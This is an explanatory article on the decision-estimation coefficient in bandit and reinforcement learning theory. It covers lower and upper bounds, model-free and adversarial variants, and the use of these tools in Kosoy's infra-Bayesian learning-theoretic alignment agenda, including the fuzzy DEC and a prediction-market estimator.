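This is the average number of blind guesses the learner needs to hit a decision within Δ of the best one when it draws them from the best fixed distribution p. It is at most 10 for ten unrelated arms, and its logarithm is of order d for d-dimensional linear bandits.

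Their lower bound uses a hypothetical algorithm that receives "ghost data", which are independent of the true model. Under the worst prior, such an algorithm succeeds with probability about 1/N. To succeed half the time, an algorithm must get about log N units of information from real data. If each round supplies a bounded amount, the number of rounds must be at least proportional to log N.

About N/Δ² rounds are always enough, up to logarithmic factors. The learner can draw somewhat more than N decisions from p. One of them is very likely near-optimal, so the learner can then run an ordinary bandit algorithm with these decisions as the arms.

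Together these bounds determine which bandit classes are learnable when rewards have Gaussian noise and means between 0 and 1. A class is learnable, meaning that some algorithm can bring the average loss below any Δ > 0 in finite time, if and only if N is finite for every Δ > 0. Learnability in this sense is a weaker requirement than regret of order T^p. The noise matters, because Hanneke and Yang showed in 2023 that for some noiseless bandit classes, whether learning is possible cannot be decided from the standard axioms of set theory.

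The result is much less informative about the speed of learning. For 1,024 unrelated arms and Δ = 0.1, log N is about 7, while N/Δ² is about 100,000. The true number of rounds is close to the larger figure for unrelated arms, but much closer to log N for linear bandits. Chen and colleagues narrow this gap by combining N with the DEC. Let T_DEC be the number of rounds that the DEC's lower bound requires. For convex classes that meet some regularity conditions, the true number of rounds is at least about the larger of T_DEC and log N, and at most about their product. If the larger of the two is 1,000, the true number is between roughly 1,000 and a million.

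Replacing the estimation complexity of the models with log N can also make the upper bound much tighter. For bandits whose average reward is a concave function of d variables, log N is about d, while the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the class is exponential in d.

### Learning values without learning the model

Model-free variants of the DEC treat all models with the same optimal value function as a single candidate. The estimation error then depends on the number of value functions instead of the number of models. In a 2023 paper, Foster and other coauthors did this with an optimistic DEC, which replaces the best reward under the true model with the reward that a candidate value function predicts. The learner therefore explores partly because some candidates predict high rewards.

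*An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) removes the optimism. Its version, Dig-DEC, subtracts two kinds of information: how much an observation would change the learner's beliefs about the value functions, and how badly the current candidates fit the model. Dig-DEC exceeds the optimistic DEC by at most a small term and can be much smaller. The paper gives a three-armed bandit on which the optimistic algorithm has regret of order √T, while the Dig-DEC algorithm's regret is at most 1, however long the run. The usual measures of fit compare only averages, so the optimistic algorithm misses information in the rest of the reward distribution, much as a DEC built on squared gaps misses the digits hidden in a reward.

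Liu and colleagues also improved the estimator. The learner needs the square of a candidate's average Bellman error, which it estimates from a batch of episodes. Squaring the batch average overestimates it, because noise adds to the square. They instead split the batch in two and multiply the averages of the halves, so the noise cancels on average.

For bilinear classes where the learner can detect errors with the same policies it uses to earn reward, this lowers regret from order T^(3/4) to T^(2/3). If the learner needs separate exploration policies, the rate improves from T^(5/6) to T^(7/9). Some classes are also Bellman complete, meaning that one step of lookahead from any candidate value function produces another candidate. For these, a further change to the estimator improves the rate from T^(2/3) to √T, which optimistic algorithms had already reached. Over a million episodes, T^(3/4)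 is about 32,000, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, ignoring constants. Liu and colleagues described the wider gap between upper and lower bounds as "largely unsolved" in October 2025.

### Environments that change between rounds

All these results, except some of Liu and colleagues' bounds, assume that one model generates all the data. If an adversary can choose a new model each round, the relevant quantity is the DEC of the model class's convex hull, which is the set of all averages of its models. An adversary that draws a model at random each round produces the same data as the average model, so the learner must handle every average. The estimation term in the upper bound becomes the logarithm of the number of policies, because the learner now estimates only which policy is best.

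Averaging can make an easy reinforcement learning problem much harder. In the earlier 20-step problem, the state shows whether the actions so far are correct. Suppose each step has two possible states, x and y, and the adversary flips a new coin for each step of each episode to decide which one means "correct". Each environment is an ordinary MDP with two states per step. But averaged over the coin flips, x and y are equally likely whatever the learner does. The learner therefore gets no information from the states and may have to try up to about a million action sequences.

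This trick is impossible if the transitions are fixed and only the rewards change. Liu and colleagues proved the first model-free regret bounds for several such problems in which the learner sees only the rewards it receives. Their bounds require the rewards to be linear in known features, and they are weaker than the bounds for a fixed environment. For example, the bound is T^(5/6) for the bilinear classes that allow T^(2/3) in a fixed environment, or T^(3/4) with Bellman completeness.

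### Computation

The DEC measures how many rounds a learner needs, not how much computing each round takes. E2D is efficient only if the learner can update its estimate and solve the min-max problem quickly. For ordinary bandits, inverse gap weighting takes time proportional to the number of arms. For tabular reinforcement learning, the learner can compute the policy cover by linear programming in time polynomial in H, S and A. There is no comparable method for an arbitrary model class, where the adversary's side of the min-max problem is a search over all models. Vovk's aggregating algorithm also keeps a weight for every model, which is impractical for very large classes. Model-free variants don't remove these obstacles, since Liu and colleagues' algorithm still solves a min-max problem over the full set of models.

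Most of the practical algorithms, like SquareCB, are for contextual bandits, which are bandits with side information. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which any standard regression method for predicting rewards handles the large class of possible reward functions. The learner then solves a min-max problem only for the current side information, where the unknowns are the average rewards of the available actions. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) applies E2D to problems in which the learner sees only a signal related to the outcome. Different outcome distributions can produce identical signals, so even unlimited data may not identify the true distribution, and the estimator can aim only to predict the signals.

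## How does Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda use the coefficient?

The learning-theoretic agenda is Vanessa Kosoy's research program in AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes the program's aim as "a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents". With such a theory, researchers could prove that a design is aligned under explicit assumptions, and then concentrate on checking those assumptions. Kosoy argues that experiments are not enough, because without a theory researchers can't easily tell whether the results carry over to larger systems and new situations.

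The agenda needs regret bounds because an agent that does well on average over many possible environments may still do badly in the one it is in. A regret bound covers each environment separately and also bounds how much data the agent needs. If an AI is meant to learn human values, for example, its designers need to know whether it can get enough information in a practical amount of time. The DEC gives such bounds for arbitrary model classes, and Kosoy's *learning theoretic agenda reading list* includes Foster, Golowich and Han's paper on it.

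But those bounds assume realizability, which means that the true environment is in the agent's model class. This cannot hold for an agent in the real world, because the agent has to be able to compute with its models, and the world is far more complex than any model a computer inside it could run. The world also contains other agents, and if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob predicts Alice the same way, neither simulation ever finishes.

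Low regret on every model in the class guarantees nothing about environments outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which all the learner's models are bandits, so observations never follow a pattern over time. The learner knows which of its two actions is worse, and plays it as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1. At the first exception, it switches permanently to the better action. In any bandit the pattern soon breaks, and the learner plays the worse action fewer than three times on average. But if the observations keep alternating, it plays the worse action forever.

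### Robust models and maximin regret

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making whose models can leave part of the world unspecified. A robust model gives a convex set of probability distributions for each decision, and nature may pick any member of the set in each round. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* illustrates this with a tiger population. If conservationists do nothing for a year, the population dies out with a probability between 0.08 and 0.2, depending on how well its subpopulations are connected. These connections change over time and are hard to measure. The robust model specifies only the range, so it is true as long as each year's probability lies within that range.

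Nature's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the learner's past decisions. A robust model can therefore cover people or other AI systems that react unpredictably to the learner. Several robust models can also be true at once. If an arm always gives a reward with probability 0.8, the models "at least 0.7" and "at least 0.5" are both true. Realizability now requires only that the class contain a true model, even if that model is vague.

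A learner can also derive a robust model from an ordinary one that is too large to use. It merges groups of states and allows each merged state the transitions of every original state in its group, and any mixture of those transitions. A policy that guarantees a certain reward in the merged model also guarantees that reward in the original.

A robust model can allow several average rewards for the same decision, so regret needs a new benchmark. Let f^M(π) be the lowest average reward that decision π can have under model M, and let π_M be the decision that maximizes it. The maximin value f^M(π_M) is the highest average reward the learner can guarantee per round. Regret against M is T times this value, minus the learner's expected total reward under the worst behavior of nature that M allows. If every set contains a single distribution, this is ordinary regret.

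Research on adversarial environments usually compares the learner with the best fixed decision in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid that benchmark in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) because no algorithm can do well against it in general. Tian, Wang and colleagues proved this in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) for games in which the learner cannot see its opponent's actions. Over T episodes of H steps, regret against the best policy in hindsight can be of order √(2^H · T) or T, whichever is smaller. Their construction resembles the earlier 20-step problem with coin flips. With 20 steps, regret can grow in proportion to T for about the first million episodes.

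The maximin benchmark may look too easy, since a learner could meet it while passing up obvious rewards. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that behaves this way in one experiment. Arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4, and would do so even if arm 1 repeatedly gave higher rewards.

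That agent has only one robust model. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on a whole class must do about as well as the best guarantee of any true model in it. Suppose the class also contains a model in which arm 1 gives a reward with probability at least 0.6. If this model is true, low regret requires an average reward close to 0.6 or higher. A more detailed class therefore sets a more demanding benchmark, but the learner has no guarantee of benefiting from a regularity that none of its models describes.

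### The fuzzy DEC

Appel and Kosoy start from the constrained DEC, in which the adversary may pick only models that the learner's decisions barely distinguish from the reference model. They define squared Hellinger distance with a factor of one half, so its maximum is 1 instead of 2.

They replace the distance between two distributions with a one-way distance between two sets:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max_{P∈Ψ} min_{Q∈Φ} D_H(P, Q)

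The distance is zero when Φ contains all of Ψ. The belief that an arm pays with probability 0.8 is at distance zero from the model "at least 0.7". In the other direction the squared distance is about 0.106, because "at least 0.7" also allows an arm that always pays. This asymmetry matches what data can reveal, since no amount of data will count against "at least 0.7" if the arm does pay with probability 0.8.

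The regret term changes too, because a robust model gives only a lower limit on a decision's reward. Appel and Kosoy use f^M(π_M) − f^M̄(π), the maximin value of M minus the reward that the reference model M̄ predicts for π.

Their last change softens the cutoff. In the constrained DEC, a model just outside the limit counts for nothing, and they could not bound regret against such models in the robust setting. In the fuzzy DEC, the adversary instead spreads weights μ over models, with a total weight of at most 1, and the limit applies to the weighted average:

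dec^f_ε(ℳ, M̄) = min_p max_μ { E[f^M(π_M) − f^M̄(π)] : E[D²_H(M̄(π) → M(π))] ≤ ε² }

Both averages are over models weighted by μ and decisions drawn from p. A model at squared distance 2ε² can have weight one half, in which case it contributes half of its regret to the average. In general, the regret term for a model at squared distance d is at most the fuzzy DEC times max(1, d/ε²).

Weighted mixtures of models also restore the connection to gamma. Let dec^o_γ be the gamma form of the DEC with the one-way distance and the new regret term. For compact model classes,

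dec^f_ε(ℳ, M̄) = min_{γ>0} ( max{dec^o_γ(ℳ, M̄), 0} + γε² )

In the fuzzy DEC, a penalty can therefore always replace the limit on information, which is not always possible in the constrained DEC. For example, if the gamma form is c/γ, the minimum is at γ = √c/ε and the fuzzy DEC is 2ε√c.

### A prediction market as the estimator

A learner whose estimates have a small Hellinger error also predicts its rewards well when the models are ordinary, but this can fail with robust models. Appel and Kosoy show this with a single arm. The true model is "at least 0.7", the arm gives a reward of 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The estimate is at distance zero from the true model in every round, yet over 10,000 rounds the predicted rewards exceed the actual ones by 1,000 in total. The estimator therefore needs two guarantees. An inaccuracy bound β limits the total squared distance from its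 estimates to any true model, and an optimism bound α limits the total excess of predicted over actual rewards.

Their Robust Universal Estimator provides both by imitating a prediction market. Each model has a bettor with some wealth, and an additional bettor, the pessimist, bets that rewards will be lower than the market predicts. In each round:

1. The market sets a forecast P for the outcome of each decision.
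2. The learner makes its decision and sees the outcome o.
3. Each model's bettor multiplies its wealth by √(Q(o)/P(o)) + D²_H(P, Q), where Q is the distribution in the model's set that is closest to the forecast.
4. The pessimist multiplies its wealth by 1 + η · (predicted reward − actual reward), where η is √(ln 2 / T), or one half if that is smaller.

Suppose the market forecasts that an arm will pay with probability 0.6, while a model requires at least 0.7. The closest allowed probability is 0.7, so the model's bettor gains 8.6% if the arm pays and loses 12.8% if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.6, the bettor breaks even on average. If it is 0.7, the bettor gains about 2.1% per round on average. With a forecast of 0.8, which the model allows, the bettor's wealth would not change.

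The market chooses the forecast that minimizes twice the sum of its squared distances to the models, weighted by the bettors' wealth, plus a small penalty for predicting high rewards. The penalty is proportional to the pessimist's wealth. At the minimum, total wealth after the bets is the same whatever happens. All the bets are fair according to the forecast, so this total must equal the wealth before the bets.

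No bettor can own more than this fixed total. With N models, each model's bettor starts with about 1/(2N) of the wealth. A bettor whose model is true tends to profit whenever the forecast is far from that model, so such forecasts cannot continue for long. Appel and Kosoy prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total inaccuracy is at most ln(2N/δ). This bound is close to the classical one for Bayesian updating.

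The pessimist starts with about half the wealth. In a run of 10,000 rounds, an arm with a reward of 0.8 against a prediction of 0.9 increases the pessimist's wealth by about 0.083% each round. At that rate, the pessimist would hold all the wealth after about 830 rounds, so the market's predictions must fall before then. In general, total optimism is at most √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))). For 1,000 models, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the inaccuracy bound is 12.2 and the optimism bound is about 470.

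For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy start from a finite set of models that approximates it, as in the classical theory. They then enlarge each model in the finite set to include all distributions within a small distance of its own set of distributions. If a model in the infinite class is true, its nearest neighbor in the finite set is also true after this enlargement, so the market can run on the finite set.

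### The regret bound

With this estimator, E2D works much as before. It solves the min-max problem in the fuzzy DEC each round, using only models that are still compatible with the inaccuracy bound. With ε = √(β/T), Appel and Kosoy prove

Regret ≤ 2T · dec^f_ε(ℳ) + α + 2Tδ

where dec^f_ε(ℳ) is the largest value over all reference models. The factor of 2 comes from the soft cutoff. If the estimate in round t is at squared distance d_t from the true model, the regret term for that round is at most dec^f_ε(ℳ) · (1 + d_t/ε²). The distances add up to at most β, which equals Tε², so the sum over all rounds is at most 2T · dec^f_ε(ℳ). The α covers the gap between predicted and actual rewards, and 2Tδ covers the small chance that one of the estimator's bounds fails.

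The classical test for learnability still applies, with the fuzzy DEC replacing the original DEC and powers of ε replacing powers of γ. To pass, a class must also have an estimator whose bounds on inaccuracy and optimism both grow no faster than T raised to some power less than 1.

The exact rates are less certain than in the classical theory. If the fuzzy DEC scales as ε^(1/2), the upper bound is T^(3/4) and the lower bound only T^(1/2), ignoring the estimation term. If it scales as ε, the lower bound does not apply.

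### Robust linear bandits and Markov decision processes

In a robust linear bandit, each model is a point in a space of dimension Z. The point determines a set of linear equations, and nature may use any distribution that satisfies them. Kosoy's earlier bound was proportional to Z²√T, while the new one is proportional to Z√T, ignoring logarithms. In the new bound, one factor of √Z comes from the fuzzy DEC and the other from estimation. Both bounds also depend on the number of equations and on two geometric quantities that have no counterpart in ordinary linear bandits. One measures the angle at which the set of solutions to the equations meets the boundary of the set of all distributions.

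The second application is tabular reinforcement learning in which nature picks each transition and reward from a set. In 2023, Kosoy listed among the agenda's goals a result that would include Tian and colleagues' game as a special case. Tian and colleagues had an efficient algorithm with regret of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), for S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps. Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms.

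Their proof uses models much simpler than the full environment. For each step and state, such a model specifies one action and a lower bound on the average of its reward plus a value assigned to the next state, and leaves everything else open. These bounds are enough to establish a maximin value, so every robust MDP has a simple stand-in of this kind. If the MDP is a true model, so is the stand-in, and low regret on the stand-in implies low regret on the MDP.

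The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states, S. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient. Because every episode starts afresh, the bound does not cover mistakes with permanent consequences, which Kosoy treats as a separate problem.

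Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* that the two results also use different benchmarks. In Tian and colleagues' game, both players act simultaneously. In Appel and Kosoy's version, nature can respond to the learner's current action, which lowers the maximin value. Suppose the learner wins 1 by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. If both choose at once, the learner can guarantee 0.5 on average by choosing at random. If the opponent sees the learner's choice first, the learner can guarantee only 0. Appel and Kosoy's adversary is stronger, but their √T bound is measured against this lower benchmark, so it does not carry over to the simultaneous game.

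In November 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues proved a √T rate for the simultaneous game as well, in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. Their bound is H^(3/2)S√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, and it holds for a benchmark at least as high as Tian and colleagues'. They used online mirror descent, a standard method for adversarial problems, instead of the DEC. Their algorithm is also inefficient, with memory that grows exponentially in the number of states.

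### The link to Garrabrant induction

Kosoy sees the market-based estimator as a bridge between infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant induction, also called logical induction. Scott Garrabrant and his coauthors designed logical induction to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The probabilities are prices in a market whose traders are computer programs, and the algorithm sets prices that no trader can exploit for unlimited profit. Both theories grew out of work on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could compute in principle but has not.

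The combination answers two objections to Garrabrant induction that Kosoy raised in 2023. That method guarantees good beliefs but not that an agent will achieve its goals, and its guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful convergence rate. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm chooses decisions as well as forecasts, and its regret bound holds after a finite number of rounds.

However, it is not yet a theory of logical uncertainty. The learner forecasts only the outcomes of its decisions, and it cannot choose to run a program whose output might help it decide. Kosoy thinks a fuller treatment needs metacognition, the ability to run programs, observe their outputs and form beliefs about computations as well as about the world.

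### An implementation without the DEC

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent in 2026, for small problems without states. It uses neither the DEC nor the prediction market, and takes the action with the best worst-case value under its current beliefs. In their main experiment, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also has some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky, and plans for the worst case.

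When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well, while one that assumed only 1% were risky had a median regret of about 610. When 99% of worlds were safe, a Bayesian agent with the correct prior had a median regret of 0.4, while the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm about 99 times and had a median regret of 39.6. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds because it never takes a risk to find out whether the better arm is safe.
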